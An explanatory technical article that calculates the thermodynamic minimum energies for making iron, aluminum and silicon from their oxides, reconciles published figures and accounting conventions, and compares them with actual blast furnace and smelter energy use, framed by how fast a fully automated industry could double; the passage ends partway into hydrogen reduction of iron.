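# Minimum and actual energy use in making iron, aluminum and silicon, and what the gap means for how fast automated industry could double

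## What a thermodynamic minimum is and why growth depends on it

Iron, aluminum and silicon are among the most common elements in the Earth's crust, and almost all of each occurs in compounds with oxygen. Thermodynamics sets the minimum energy needed to break those compounds apart, and every working plant uses more. For most of industrial history this gap mattered because of fuel bills, and lately also because of carbon emissions. A newer question is how much faster automated industry, in which machines build more machines and the power plants that run them, could double if its materials took less energy to make.

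The question of how fast industry could double comes from work on what happens once AI and robots can do all the labor in industry. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses U.S. government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate that a fully automated economy with 2017 production methods could double its output about once a year. If that economy replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's production costs, doubling would take closer to two years. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), a self-described rough research note, starts from the ratio of annual U.S. manufacturing output to the capital used to produce it. That ratio implies a doubling time of about two years, which Forethought shortens to roughly one, mainly because it expects AI to run factories more productively. Both estimates use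 dollar figures for existing industry, so neither helps much in working out how far the limit on growth would move if smelters and furnaces used less energy, which requires figures in joules and kilograms.

Daehn, Allanore and Olivetti (2024), in *A key feedback loop*, modeled the physical side, in which energy infrastructure requires metals and metals require energy. At the pace of an ordinary energy transition, this loop is a fairly weak constraint. Building low-carbon infrastructure takes at most 22 exajoules (22 billion billion joules) a year in their middle case, compared with the 38 exajoules a year that the energy industry now uses for its own operations. By contrast, an industry trying to double every few months would have to put much of its energy into its own expansion.

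The metals industry already uses about 10 percent of the world's energy supply, according to *Unraveling the thermodynamics and mechanism behind the lowering of reduction temperatures* (2025). *The Energy Required to Produce Materials* (Gutowski, Sahni and colleagues, 2013) lists steel, aluminum, cement, paper and plastics as the five materials that dominate energy use in materials production. Silicon is not on that list, but it matters here because solar panels and chips need it in very pure form.

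### Ores, reduction and the Gibbs floor

An oxide ore is rock in which the wanted element is chemically bonded to oxygen. The main iron ore, hematite (Fe₂O₃), is close in composition to ordinary rust. Aluminum comes from alumina (Al₂O₃), which refiners extract from bauxite, and silicon comes from quartz (SiO₂). Removing the oxygen is called reduction. A plant can do this by combining the oxygen with another substance, called the reductant, which is usually carbon or hydrogen. In a blast furnace, coke and powdered coal supply both the chemical work and the heat, according to Daehn and colleagues. A plant can also drive the oxygen off with an electric current, and many plants combine the two methods. In an aluminum smelter, a current splits alumina dissolved in molten salt, and the oxygen reacts with a carbon electrode and leaves as carbon dioxide.

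In damp air, iron turns back into oxide on its own and releases energy. Reduction reverses that change, so it requires work. The least work needed at a fixed temperature and pressure is the change in Gibbs free energy, ΔG.

Water, the oxide of hydrogen, is a simple example. *Terraforming Mars* (2026), a paper on the industrial effort of giving that planet a breathable atmosphere, puts the minimum energy for splitting water at 474 kJ per mole of oxygen released, or 14.8 MJ per kilogram of oxygen. Suppose an inventor could do it with 400 kJ. Recombining the hydrogen and oxygen in an ideal fuel cell would return 474 kJ of work, leaving the original water and a surplus of 74 kJ drawn from the heat of the room. A ship could repeat this cycle to cross the ocean on heat from the seawater, without fuel or anything colder to reject heat to. The second law of thermodynamics rules out such an engine,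 so the 400 kJ method is impossible too.

The argument depends only on the starting materials and end products, not on how the inventor's device works, and it applies equally to iron oxide. Blast furnaces, electrolytic cells and processes not yet invented all have the same minimum, the Gibbs floor, which for these oxides is the least work needed to turn them into their elements at room temperature and pressure. The floor is therefore useful even where no plant exists. The Mars paper multiplies it by the mass of oxygen required and gets an average power of about 380 terawatts for a thousand years, before counting machine losses.

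### Gibbs free energy, enthalpy and exergy

The glass of water also separates three quantities that are easy to confuse. Releasing a mole of oxygen from it absorbs about 572 kJ in total. This total is the change in enthalpy, ΔH. Only 474 kJ of it has to come from the battery as work. The remainder, nearly 100 kJ, can enter as heat, and a cell running slowly enough would soak it up from the surrounding air. The two are related by

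$$\Delta G = \Delta H - T\,\Delta S$$

where T is the absolute temperature and ΔS is the change in entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. Letting a gas loose raises entropy. Iron, aluminum and silicon oxides all release oxygen gas when they come apart, so for them too the enthalpy requirement is somewhat above the Gibbs floor.

Exergy is the part of energy that could in principle become work. All of the battery's 474 kJ is exergy. The heat from the room has none, because everything nearby is at the same temperature and no engine can run on it. Hotter heat contains a larger share of exergy. If the surroundings are at absolute temperature T₀, the fraction of heat at temperature T that is exergy is 1 − T₀/T, or about 37 percent at 200 °C and 83 percent at 1,500 °C. *An empirical assessment of sector-level exergy analysis* (Cooper, Hammond and Norman, 2017) recommends exergy for judging how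 far a system could improve, because it accounts for both the quantity and quality of energy.

Exergy also settles a puzzle about hot furnaces. As T rises, the term TΔS grows and ΔG shrinks, so it can look as if a plant gets under the floor simply by running hot. What happens is that the plant swaps work for heat, and the heat now has to be hot. If ΔH and ΔS stay roughly constant, and the plant recovers the warmth in its products, the full bill is

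$$(\Delta H - T\Delta S) + T\Delta S\left(1 - \frac{T_0}{T}\right) = \Delta H - T_0\,\Delta S$$

The first bracket is the work and the second term is the exergy of the heat. T cancels, leaving the room-temperature Gibbs floor, so the reaction temperature doesn't change the floor. In practice, though, reactions often need high temperatures to proceed. For instance, hydrogen reduces chromium oxide only above about 1,100 °C, according to *Unraveling the thermodynamics*.

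### Energy payback time and the simplest growth bound

The energy payback time of a power system is the time it needs to deliver as much energy as went into building it. Take a fleet of solar panels with total output P and payback time τ. Building the fleet took energy equal to Pτ, so each extra unit of output costs τ units of energy. If every joule the fleet delivers goes into making more panels, then

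$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{P}{\tau}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g \le \frac{1}{\tau} \quad \text{and} \quad t_{\text{double}} \ge 0.693\,\tau$$

with g the growth rate. A payback time of 100 days caps growth at 1 percent a day and means a doubling time of at least 69 days. The doubling time is shorter than the payback time because new panels start helping to build others before the old ones have paid for themselves.

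This is an upper limit on the growth rate, because it assumes that panels start working as soon as the energy to make them has been spent and that nothing else in the economy uses power. If only half the output goes into expansion, the doubling time rises from 69 days to 139. The factories that make the panels also require energy, and construction takes time, which both lower the limit further.

Energy analysts more often quote a different figure, the energy a system returns over its life divided by the energy invested in it. Daehn and colleagues warn that assumptions and system boundaries can easily shift that ratio. It is also a poor guide to growth because it depends on how long the system lasts. Panels that last 25 years and pay back their energy in one year have a ratio of 25, as do panels that last 100 days and pay back in four days, but the second kind could multiply about 90 times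 faster.

Process energy determines only part of τ, so the benefit of more efficient plants depends on both how far they are from the Gibbs minimum and what share of the embodied energy they use. Suppose, for illustration, that reducing oxides accounts for half of the energy embodied in a panel with a 100-day payback, and that the plants doing it use twice the Gibbs minimum. Plants running at that minimum would cut the panel's total embodied energy by a quarter, shortening the payback to 75 days and the minimum doubling time from 69 days to 52.

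### How accounting changes the gap

Published gaps for the same plant can differ by a factor of two or more and all be correct, partly because studies count electricity differently. In *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Saving Opportunities*, a study of U.S. steelmaking for the Department of Energy, Jamison, Kramer and colleagues (2015) distinguish onsite energy from primary energy. Onsite energy, or delivered energy, is what a plant consumes within its gates. Primary energy also includes the losses in generating electricity and steam elsewhere and bringing them to the plant. A kilowatt-hour of electricity counts as 3.6 MJ of onsite energy, but as 9 MJ of primary energy if the power station turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity.

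A payback calculation is wrong if it mixes primary and delivered energy. A panel that takes 100 MJ of electricity to make and delivers 1 MJ a day pays back in 100 days. Counting the input as primary energy and the output as delivered energy raises the payback time to 250 days and the minimum doubling time from 69 days to 173. The extra 150 MJ is energy that a fuel-burning power station would lose while generating the electricity, so it doesn't apply to an industry that runs on solar power.

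Carbon is harder to classify. Coke in a blast furnace is both a reductant and a fuel, and it also holds up the column of ore, as worldsteel's *Energy use in the steel industry* explains, so any split between "material" and "energy" is partly an accounting choice. Jamison and colleagues leave out feedstock energy, meaning combustible material that a plant uses for something other than fuel. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Manufacturing Energy and Carbon Footprint* (2018) also leaves it out of the onsite and primary totals for steel, but includes it in a separate total, "Energy for All Purposes." Using the onsite or primary total can therefore omit part of the energy used to reduce the ore. According to worldsteel, coal supplies 70 to 80 percent of the energy for steel made by the blast furnace route, so how it is counted can matter more than anything else in the calculation.

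Energy figures also depend on which steps they include. Some studies include the mining, preparation and transport of raw materials, which Worldsteel puts at about 10 percent of the total energy for blast furnace steel, while others start with ore at the plant gate.

A hypothetical plant making a metal with a Gibbs floor of 10 MJ/kg shows how the choices add up. For each kilogram of metal, the plant uses 10 MJ of electricity plus carbon containing 10 MJ of chemical energy, and the mine that supplies the plant burns 5 MJ of diesel. The power station is 40 percent efficient.

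| Accounting (MJ per kg of metal) | Electricity | Carbon | Mining | Total | Multiple of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered, carbon left out, plant only | 10 | – | – | 10 | 1.0 |
| Delivered, carbon counted, plant only | 10 | 10 | – | 20 | 2.0 |
| Primary, carbon counted, plant only | 25 | 10 | – | 35 | 3.5 |
| Primary, carbon counted, mine included | 25 | 10 | 5 | 40 | 4.0 |

The same plant can come out at twice the minimum or four times the minimum, depending on how the comparison is made. The top row is wrong. It makes the plant look perfectly efficient because it compares the minimum for all the work of removing oxygen with the energy used for only some of that work.

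Problems with reported statistics make comparisons with the minimum even less reliable. Kerekeš, Burdack and colleagues (2025), in *Regional patterns of global industrial energy demands*, compared reported energy use in five heavy industries with theoretical minimums for 16 world regions, and found regional averages between 2.04 and 5.79 times the minimum. These averages are not a reliable ranking of furnace efficiency. South Korea had the highest ratio in non-ferrous metals, which the researchers attribute largely to its aluminum plate industry. The country makes no primary aluminum, and the energy for processing plate is included in the reported use but not in the calculated minimum. For India, international statistics listed about 70 petajoules for the whole non-ferrous sector in 2018, when even the best available plants would have needed 205. One Indian producer, Hindalco, had used about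 270 petajoules the year before. Where a ratio was below one, Kerekeš and colleagues replaced it with the average of the other regions.

Jamison and colleagues report that the best existing technology would save the U.S. steel industry 240 trillion Btu a year. That is 24 percent of the 999 trillion Btu the industry was using, but they report it as 39 percent because they count only the energy used above the thermodynamic minimum.

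From here on, energy figures are delivered energy and include the reductant's chemical energy, and any figure on another basis is flagged. This convention counts a megajoule of heat the same as a megajoule of electricity, although heat can do less work. That causes little distortion for electricity and carbon, because nearly all of their energy is exergy. Burning a mole of carbon releases 394 kJ, whether measured as heat or as free energy. For hydrogen, the figures are 286 kJ of heat and 237 kJ of free energy per mole. The distortion is greatest for low-temperature steam, so a plant that uses a lot of it will look further from its thermodynamic minimum than it is.

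## Calculating the minimum energy for iron, aluminum and silicon

Calculating each Gibbs floor takes one number from a thermochemical table and one division. The number is the Gibbs free energy of formation, the change in free energy when a mole of a compound forms from its elements, here at 25 °C and one bar of pressure. It is negative for stable oxides, and the minimum work needed to separate them into their elements is the same number with the sign reversed. *Thermodynamic properties of minerals and related substances* (Robie and Hemingway, 1995), a U.S. Geological Survey compilation, lists −744.4 kJ per mole for hematite, −1,582.3 for corundum (crystalline alumina) and −856.3 for quartz.

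### The three Gibbs floors

A mole of hematite splits into two moles of iron and one and a half moles of oxygen gas:

$$\mathrm{Fe_2O_3 \rightarrow 2\,Fe + \tfrac{3}{2}\,O_2}, \qquad \Delta G = +744.4\ \text{kJ}$$

Two moles of iron weigh 111.7 grams. Alumina also yields two moles of metal, weighing 53.96 grams, and quartz yields one mole of silicon, weighing 28.09 grams. The floors are therefore

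$$\text{Fe: } \frac{744.4\ \text{kJ}}{0.1117\ \text{kg}} = 6.66\ \text{MJ/kg}, \qquad \text{Al: } \frac{1582.3}{0.05396} = 29.3\ \text{MJ/kg}, \qquad \text{Si: } \frac{856.3}{0.02809} = 30.5\ \text{MJ/kg}$$

or 1.85, 8.15 and 8.47 kWh/kg. The compilation puts the uncertainty in each input at 1.3 kJ or less, which is under 0.2 percent. So when two careful studies give minimums a third apart, they have almost certainly calculated different things.

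Figures for the minimum most often differ in whether they count work or total energy. The same table gives enthalpies of formation of −826.2, −1,675.7 and −910.7 kJ per mole. Dividing as before gives enthalpy requirements of 7.40 MJ/kg for iron, 31.1 for aluminum and 32.4 for silicon. These are 11 percent above the Gibbs minimum for iron and about 6 percent above it for the other two. A hot furnace can't draw this extra energy from a cool room, so in practice the plant has to supply it.

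Iron has a lower minimum energy per kilogram than aluminum or silicon for two reasons. First, it holds its oxygen less tightly. Removing a kilogram of oxygen takes 15.5 MJ from hematite, barely more than the 14.8 MJ for water, but 26.8 MJ from quartz and 33.0 MJ from alumina. Second, iron atoms are heavy. Iron and aluminum both have one and a half oxygen atoms per metal atom in these ores, but an iron atom weighs about twice as much, so a kilogram of iron comes with 0.43 kg of oxygen to remove and a kilogram of aluminum with 0.89 kg. Silicon has light atoms and two oxygens for each, so a kilogram comes with 1.14 kg. Each of the two differences roughly doubles the minimum energy for aluminum relative to iron, and together they make it 4.4 times as high per kilogram. Per liter the gap is much smaller, about 52 MJ for iron and 79 MJ for aluminum, because iron is nearly three times as dense.

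For an industry that builds its own power supply, these energy minimums limit how much material a given power output can produce. One kilowatt running for a day delivers 86.4 MJ. At the Gibbs free energy minimum, that is enough to make 13 kg of iron, but only 2.9 kg of aluminum or 2.8 kg of silicon. A designer who wants a short energy payback time therefore has a reason to use steel instead of aluminum wherever weight doesn't matter, and improvements in smelting can't entirely remove that reason.

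The minimum energy depends slightly on the starting mineral. Magnetite (Fe₃O₄), another iron ore, has less oxygen per iron atom than hematite, and its minimum is 6.04 MJ/kg. Starting from silica glass instead of quartz changes silicon's minimum by less than 1 percent. Much of the aluminum in bauxite is in gibbsite, a hydroxide, and turning gibbsite into alumina and liquid water adds about 0.3 MJ per kilogram of aluminum. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Requirements for Aluminum Production* (2007) gives a theoretical minimum for the same step that works out to about 3.4 MJ per kilogram of aluminum, eleven times as much. Both figures are correct, but the larger one is an enthalpy and assumes that the water leaves as steam, so it includes the heat of boiling, very little of which counts as work at room temperature.

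### Heating and melting the product

The Gibbs floor is for a cold, solid product, but most plants deliver liquid metal. *Theoretical Minimum Energies To Produce Steel for Selected Conditions* (Fruehan, Fortini and colleagues, 2000) calculates that heating iron from room temperature and melting it takes 1,274 MJ per tonne, or 1.27 MJ/kg. Heating the metal another 60 degrees, so that it doesn't start to freeze at once, adds only 0.05 MJ/kg. For aluminum at 960 °C, a typical smelter temperature, the Department of Energy's figure is 0.39 kWh/kg, or 1.40 MJ/kg.

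Silicon takes far more energy to heat and melt, 3.07 MJ/kg based on the Geological Survey data. Melting it at 1,412 °C accounts for 1.79 MJ/kg of that, about seven times the figure for iron, because silicon's bonds absorb more energy as they loosen and its atoms are lighter. A plant that casts silicon, lets it cool and later melts it again to grow crystals must supply the 3.07 MJ/kg twice, unless it captures the heat.

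In principle, an ideal engine could recover part of the heat in a liquid metal as work while the metal cools. This recoverable part, the exergy, calculated from the entropies, is about 0.9 MJ/kg for molten iron, 0.8 for aluminum and 2.3 for silicon. The strict minimum work for making *molten* iron is therefore about 7.6 MJ/kg, although the total energy required, including both heat and work, is 8.6 or 8.7 MJ/kg.

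### Hot cells and carbon

Running the cell hot and feeding it carbon also change the figures that people quote for electrolysis. Both reduce the electrical work but not the total energy needed to make aluminum.

Take the hot cell first. Splitting alumina raises entropy by 313 joules per kelvin for each mole, so at 960 °C (1,233 K) the term TΔS has grown to 386 kJ. If ΔH and ΔS stay roughly constant, the work needed falls to

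$$\Delta G = 1675.7 - 1233 \times 0.3133 \approx 1289\ \text{kJ}$$

which is 6.64 kWh per kilogram of aluminum instead of 8.15. The missing 1.5 kWh is now heat, and it has to arrive at 960 °C. A solar furnace or a very hot reactor might supply it. In an ordinary smelter it comes from the same wires as the rest, as current flowing through the resistance of the molten salt.

Now add a carbon anode, the electrode where the oxygen comes off. The reaction becomes

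$$\mathrm{2\,Al_2O_3 + 3\,C \rightarrow 4\,Al + 3\,CO_2}$$

Forming carbon dioxide releases 394.4 kJ of free energy per mole, so the remaining work is 2 × 1,582.3 − 3 × 394.4 = 1,981 kJ for 107.9 grams of aluminum, or 5.10 kWh/kg, compared with 8.15 kWh/kg without carbon. The cell burns 0.33 kg of carbon per kilogram of aluminum, which supplies the other 3.05 kWh of free energy.

The table splits the enthalpy requirement for aluminum in four ways, before melting. Carbon appears at its heat of combustion.

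| Minimum for aluminum (kWh/kg) | Electrical work | Heat | Carbon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carbon, 25 °C | 8.15 | 0.48 | – | 8.63 |
| No carbon, 960 °C | 6.64 | 1.99 | – | 8.63 |
| Carbon anode, 25 °C | 5.10 | 0.49 | 3.04 | 8.63 |
| Carbon anode, 960 °C | 3.57 | 2.02 | 3.04 | 8.63 |

Electrical work ranges from 8.15 down to 3.57 kWh/kg while the total stays put.

Each aluminum atom has to take up three electrons, so every kilogram of aluminum needs at least 2,980 ampere-hours of charge. Dividing the minimum electrical work by that charge gives a minimum voltage of 2.7 volts without carbon at room temperature and 1.2 volts with carbon at 960 °C. A working cell runs at about 4.6 volts.

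Carbon supplies a much larger share of the energy needed to reduce some oxides than others. It supplies 394 kJ for each mole of oxygen it removes when it burns to carbon dioxide. Hematite requires 496 kJ per mole of oxygen, so carbon supplies about four-fifths of the energy. The share is 46 percent for quartz and 37 percent for alumina.

Heat can make up the rest, because at high temperatures carbon leaves as carbon monoxide and each oxygen molecule becomes two molecules of gas. This adds so much entropy that ΔG turns negative above some temperature, and the reaction then runs on heat and carbon with no electrical work. With the same approximation as before, the Geological Survey data give a threshold near 700 °C for FeO (the last iron oxide to be reduced), 1,640 °C for quartz and 2,040 °C for alumina. The approximation is crude, but the order is reliable and matches industrial practice.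 Iron comes out of fuel-burning furnaces, silicon needs the heat of an electric arc, and aluminum smelters use electrolysis.

Carbon that leaves as carbon monoxide takes energy with it, because the gas is still a fuel. For silicon, the reaction SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO absorbs 24.6 MJ per kilogram and consumes carbon with a fuel value of another 28.0 MJ. Of that 52.6 MJ, the carbon monoxide carries off 20.2 MJ. The remaining 32.4 MJ is the enthalpy requirement given earlier, but a plant can get down to that figure only if it uses the gas.

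The Department of Energy's minimum for making aluminum with carbon and heat alone works the same way. It is 7.32 kWh/kg, between the minimums of 5.99 kWh/kg for electrolysis with carbon and 9.03 kWh/kg for electrolysis without it. All three figures include melting. Each comes to 9.03 kWh/kg after adding the fuel value of any carbon used and subtracting that of any carbon monoxide produced.

### Reconciling published minimums

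For iron, the "absolute theoretical minimum" of Fruehan and colleagues is 8,620 MJ per tonne, or 8.62 MJ/kg, which is higher than the Gibbs floor of 6.66 MJ/kg because it includes more heat. They assume that pure hematite gives up its oxygen at room temperature and that the iron is then heated and melted. Subtracting their 1.27 MJ/kg for heating and melting leaves an enthalpy of 7.35 MJ/kg. The Geological Survey data give 7.40 MJ/kg, and the difference is within the 1 to 3 percent uncertainty that Fruehan and colleagues attach to their results. Subtracting the 0.73 MJ/kg that could enter as room-temperature heat leaves 6.62 MJ/kg, which differs from the Gibbs floor by about the same small amount.

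| Step from the published figure to the floor | MJ per kg of iron |
|---|---|
| Fruehan and colleagues, molten iron from pure ore | 8.62 |
| Less heating and melting | −1.27 |
| Less heat that could come from the surroundings | −0.73 |
| Difference between data sources | +0.05 |
| Gibbs floor (rounded) | 6.66 |

The same study gives two other minimums that could be mistaken for competing estimates. The minimum for hot metal, the liquid iron that a blast furnace makes, is 9.8 GJ per tonne, against 13 to 14 in actual plants. Hot metal is about 5 percent carbon, and the 50 kg of carbon in each tonne holds 1.6 GJ of fuel energy, which accounts for most of the difference from 8.62. The 9.8 GJ minimum also subtracts all the energy in the furnace's exhaust gas, about 5.5 GJ per tonne. It rises to 10.4 GJ when the calculation includes the rock impurities in real ore and the ash in real coke.

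The minimum for steel is lower, at 7.9 GJ per tonne. Making steel from hot metal burns off the carbon, and the heat melts scrap, in this case 290 kg per tonne of hot metal. The scrap doesn't have to be reduced again, so the average energy per tonne of steel falls, even though reducing the ore takes as much energy as before. An industry that doubles every few months will have little old scrap relative to what it is building, so the figure for iron from ore is the better guide for it.

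The best-known minimum for aluminum is about 6.3 kWh/kg, well below the Gibbs floor of 8.15 kWh/kg. *Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance* gives it as 6.34 kWh/kg of direct current, for a cell in which all the current goes into making aluminum and no carbon is wasted. This figure is below the floor because it counts only electricity and leaves out the 3.04 kWh/kg in the carbon anode. With the anode included, the minimum is about 9.4 kWh/kg, which is above the floor, as it must be.

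The Department of Energy's corresponding electricity figure is 5.99 kWh/kg. About half of the gap between 5.99 and 6.34 arises because the lower figure assumes that the carbon dioxide leaves at room temperature. In practice it leaves at 960 °C, which raises the minimum to 6.16. The cause of the remaining 0.18 is less clear. *Recent Research* discusses several small energy demands, such as warming the anode assembly and melting the crust that covers the cell, that together come to around 0.3 kWh/kg, so differences in how studies count these could explain it. The paper's other figure, 7.05 kWh/kg, isn't a minimum in the same sense, because it allows for 10.5 percent of the current being wasted and for half a kilogram of carbon per kilogram of metal.

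The Department of Energy puts the minimum energy for making the carbon anode at 4.1 kWh per kilogram of aluminum, rather than 3.04, because it counts the fuel value of all the coke and pitch that go into the anode, including pitch lost in baking. That is a fair way to count the energy in a product made from oil and coal, but it doesn't measure the energy that the carbon contributes to reducing alumina.

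### The minimum work of separation

Reduction isn't the whole job, because the element usually comes out impure. Mixing raises entropy, so undoing it takes work. For an ideal mixture, in which the atoms are scattered at random and don't care who their neighbors are, the least work for complete separation is

$$W_{\min} = -RT\sum_i x_i \ln x_i$$

per mole of mixture. R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, and x_i is the fraction of the atoms that are of kind i. The logarithms come from counting the ways to arrange the atoms. Robie and Hemingway's compilation contains a ready check on the formula. In some feldspars, one aluminum atom and three silicon atoms share four positions in the crystal, and random placement adds 18.7 J/mol·K of entropy. The formula gives 4 × 8.314 × 0.562, which is the same number.

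Metallurgical-grade silicon might be 98.5 percent pure. Treating the other 1.5 percent as one kind of atom, the minimum at room temperature is

$$8.314 \times 298 \times (0.985 \times 0.0151 + 0.015 \times 4.20) \approx 193\ \text{J/mol}$$

A mole of silicon weighs 28 grams, so this is 6.9 kJ/kg, or 0.0019 kWh/kg. Getting the silicon out of quartz takes at least 4,400 times as much energy.

That figure is for perfect purity. Removing the last impurities adds little to the minimum energy, although making silicon pure enough for chips is hard in practice. As impurity atoms get rarer, the minimum work needed to remove each one grows only with the logarithm of their rarity, while the number left to remove falls in proportion to their concentration. Going from one impurity atom per million to none takes at least 1.3 joules per kilogram.

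Real impurities don't mix quite ideally with silicon, since metals such as iron bond with it. But even if each mole of impurity took 100 kJ to separate, the minimum would rise by only 0.015 kWh/kg. Purification plants use thousands of times the minimum energy needed to undo the mixing, so unmixing accounts for almost none of their energy use.

The formula gives a negligible minimum energy for separating the minerals in ore, because it depends on the number of particles mixed, and ore is a mixture of grains rather than individual atoms. A kilogram of ore made of hematite and quartz grains a tenth of a millimeter across contains a few hundred million grains, compared with some 10²⁵ atoms. The minimum work to sort the grains is less than a trillionth of a joule. The energy used in mining goes into breaking the rock to free the grains and then moving all of it, and most of the energy in a crushing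 mill ends up as heat.

The formula also understates how much energy use rises as ore gets poorer. If the share of metal in a rock falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, so its energy use per tonne roughly doubles. The minimum work of separation would rise by only 12 percent, even if the metal were dispersed atom by atom. For mining, tonnes of rock per tonne of metal is therefore a much better guide to energy use than entropy. Iron, aluminum and silicon have an advantage here because their ores are rich.

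The table lists the minimum energies. The figures for molten materials are enthalpies at the melting point for iron and silicon and at 960 °C for aluminum. The molten iron figure is from Fruehan and colleagues.

| | Gibbs floor, MJ/kg | Gibbs floor, kWh/kg | Enthalpy requirement, MJ/kg | Enthalpy requirement, kWh/kg | Molten product, MJ/kg | Molten product, kWh/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron from hematite | 6.66 | 1.85 | 7.40 | 2.05 | 8.62 | 2.39 |
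| Aluminum from alumina | 29.3 | 8.15 | 31.1 | 8.63 | 32.5 | 9.03 |
| Silicon from quartz | 30.5 | 8.47 | 32.4 | 9.01 | 35.5 | 9.86 |

| | Minimum work of separation, MJ/kg | Minimum work of separation, kWh/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Removing 1.5 percent impurities from silicon | 0.0069 | 0.0019 |

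## Iron: blast furnaces, hydrogen and electrolysis

About 71 percent of the world's steel still starts in a blast furnace, according to *Optimal sizing of a hydrogen-based direct reduced iron-electric arc furnace system* (2026). Energy figures for steel are usually given in gigajoules per tonne (1 GJ/t equals 1 MJ/kg). In these units, the Gibbs floor for iron is 6.66 GJ/t.

### From ore to rolled steel

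The blast furnace route begins with two steps that prepare the raw materials. In the first, ovens bake coal without air, which drives off gas and tar and leaves coke, a hard, porous carbon. Fruehan and colleagues calculate that heating the coal to 1,100 °C takes at least 2.0 GJ per tonne of coke. Actual ovens used 5.4 to 6.2 GJ, even after a credit for the gas and other by-products. Many plants then quench the hot coke with water, and its heat leaves as steam.

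The second step is sintering or pelletizing, which fuses powdery ore into lumps so that gas can flow between them. Plants heat the ore to about 1,350 °C, which takes at least 1.2 GJ per tonne of lumps and took 1.5 to 1.7 GJ in practice. They come close to the minimum because the process is simple. But the lumps usually cool before they reach the blast furnace, which has to heat them again.

In the blast furnace, ore, coke and limestone move down a tall shaft while preheated air blows in near the bottom. The coke burns to carbon monoxide, which rises through the ore and removes its oxygen. Fruehan and colleagues use 500 kg of coke and coal per tonne of hot metal as a typical amount. With 5 percent ash, that fuel contains 475 kg of carbon, with an energy content of about 15.6 GJ. Roughly 5.5 GJ leaves at the top in the exhaust gas, and another 1.6 GJ leaves as carbon dissolved in the iron.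 The exhaust gas still holds much of its carbon monoxide because carbon dioxide can oxidize hot iron again, which stalls the reaction. Better insulation wouldn't prevent this loss.

That gas is a poor fuel, but steelworks use it to heat the air for the furnace and raise steam for electricity. According to worldsteel, gases from the coke ovens, blast furnace and converter typically cover more than 60 percent of a plant's energy requirements. Jamison and colleagues report that of the 373 trillion Btu that entered U.S. steel mills as feedstock in 2010, mostly as coal, 307 trillion came back as by-product energy. Counting both the coal and the gas as inputs therefore counts the same energy twice.

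The oxygen converter then blows oxygen through the hot metal to burn off its carbon, and the heat also melts some scrap. The converter itself uses only 0.2 to 0.4 GJ per tonne of steel, according to Fruehan and colleagues. The carbon leaves mainly as carbon monoxide, which could release about another 1 GJ per tonne if the plant captured and burned it. Some iron also escapes. If 1 percent of the iron boils away and becomes oxide dust, the plant loses 0.14 GJ per tonne, counting both the heat of boiling and the energy that earlier steps put into the metal.

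Casting turns the liquid steel into slabs, and most of the steel's heat goes into cooling water and the surrounding air. Rolling mills then reheat the slabs to about 1,200 °C and squeeze them into sheet. Flattening a 25-centimeter slab to 2 millimeters takes only 0.025 GJ per tonne. Heating a cold slab takes 0.825 GJ per tonne, 33 times as much, and a slab that arrives at 900 °C still needs 0.27 GJ per tonne.

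### Fruehan's comparison and today's average

The comparison that Fruehan and colleagues published in 2000 is now mainly of historical interest, but few later sources set out the steps so clearly. The plant figures are averages for the United States, Japan and Europe in the 1990s. They count electricity as delivered and give full credit for exhaust gas. The middle column shows what the paper calls the "practical minimum," which is a theoretical minimum recalculated for conditions such as impure ore and cold slabs, not a forecast of what new technology could do.

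| GJ per tonne of product | Plants in the 1990s | Minimum under realistic conditions | Absolute minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot metal | 13–14 | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| Liquid steel, oxygen converter | 10.5–11.5 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Liquid steel, scrap in an arc furnace | 2.1–2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Hot rolling | 2.0–2.4 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| Cold rolling | 1.0–1.4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The ratio of actual to minimum energy is a poor guide to where the savings are. Hot rolling uses about 80 times its minimum, but eliminating all the excess would save only about 2.2 GJ per tonne. Hot metal uses less than 1.5 times its minimum, yet bringing it down to 10.4 GJ per tonne would save 2.6 to 3.6 GJ. The largest saving, which is not in the table, would come from eliminating coking and ore preparation, which together used 4.3 to 5.0 GJ per tonne of steel. Neither is necessary in theory, since a furnace that could run on raw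 coal and powdered ore would not need them.

Adding up the steps gives 17 to 19 GJ per tonne of hot-rolled steel made by the blast furnace route in the 1990s.

Worldsteel reports an industry average of 20.95 GJ per tonne of steel in 2024, down from about 50 in the 1960s. That is 3.1 times the Gibbs floor, but the ratio doesn't mean much because the average includes steel not made from ore. Electric furnaces make nearly 30 percent of the world's steel, mostly by melting scrap, which needs no reduction. Weighting the table's two minimums for liquid steel by each route's share of production gives a minimum of about 6.0 GJ/t and a ratio of 3.5. This ratio is still inexact because the 20.95 GJ covers more than making liquid steel. Worldsteel also doesn't specify in its summary whether it counts electricity as delivered or primary energy.

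The long decline in energy use per tonne is hard to interpret for the same reason. Jamison and colleagues report that electric furnaces went from 28 percent of US steel output in 1980 to 61 percent in 2010. If steel from ore had taken 18 GJ per tonne throughout and steel from scrap 4.5, that shift alone would have cut the national average by 31 percent. Plants also became more efficient, for example through continuous casting, which wastes less metal than pouring separate ingots.

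Recent gains in blast furnace efficiency are small. Mysteel, a Chinese market-data company, reports that 143 Chinese steelmakers cut energy use from 2023 levels by 2.5 percent in blast furnaces and 12.2 percent in converters, under a national plan that ran to 2025. Based on Fruehan and colleagues' figures for energy use, the blast furnace cut saves about 0.3 GJ per tonne of hot metal, while the converter cut saves less than 0.05 GJ per tonne of steel.

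### Hydrogen reduction

Hydrogen can replace the carbon monoxide:

$$\mathrm{Fe_2O_3 + 3\,H_2 \rightarrow 2\,Fe + 3\,H_2O}$$

Three moles of hydrogen (6.05 grams) yield two moles of iron (111.7 grams), so each tonne of iron takes 54 kg of hydrogen. The reaction runs in a shaft furnace much like those that already reduce ore with natural gas. Ore pellets sink through the shaft as hot hydrogen rises, and the iron comes out solid and porous, so the industry calls it sponge iron.

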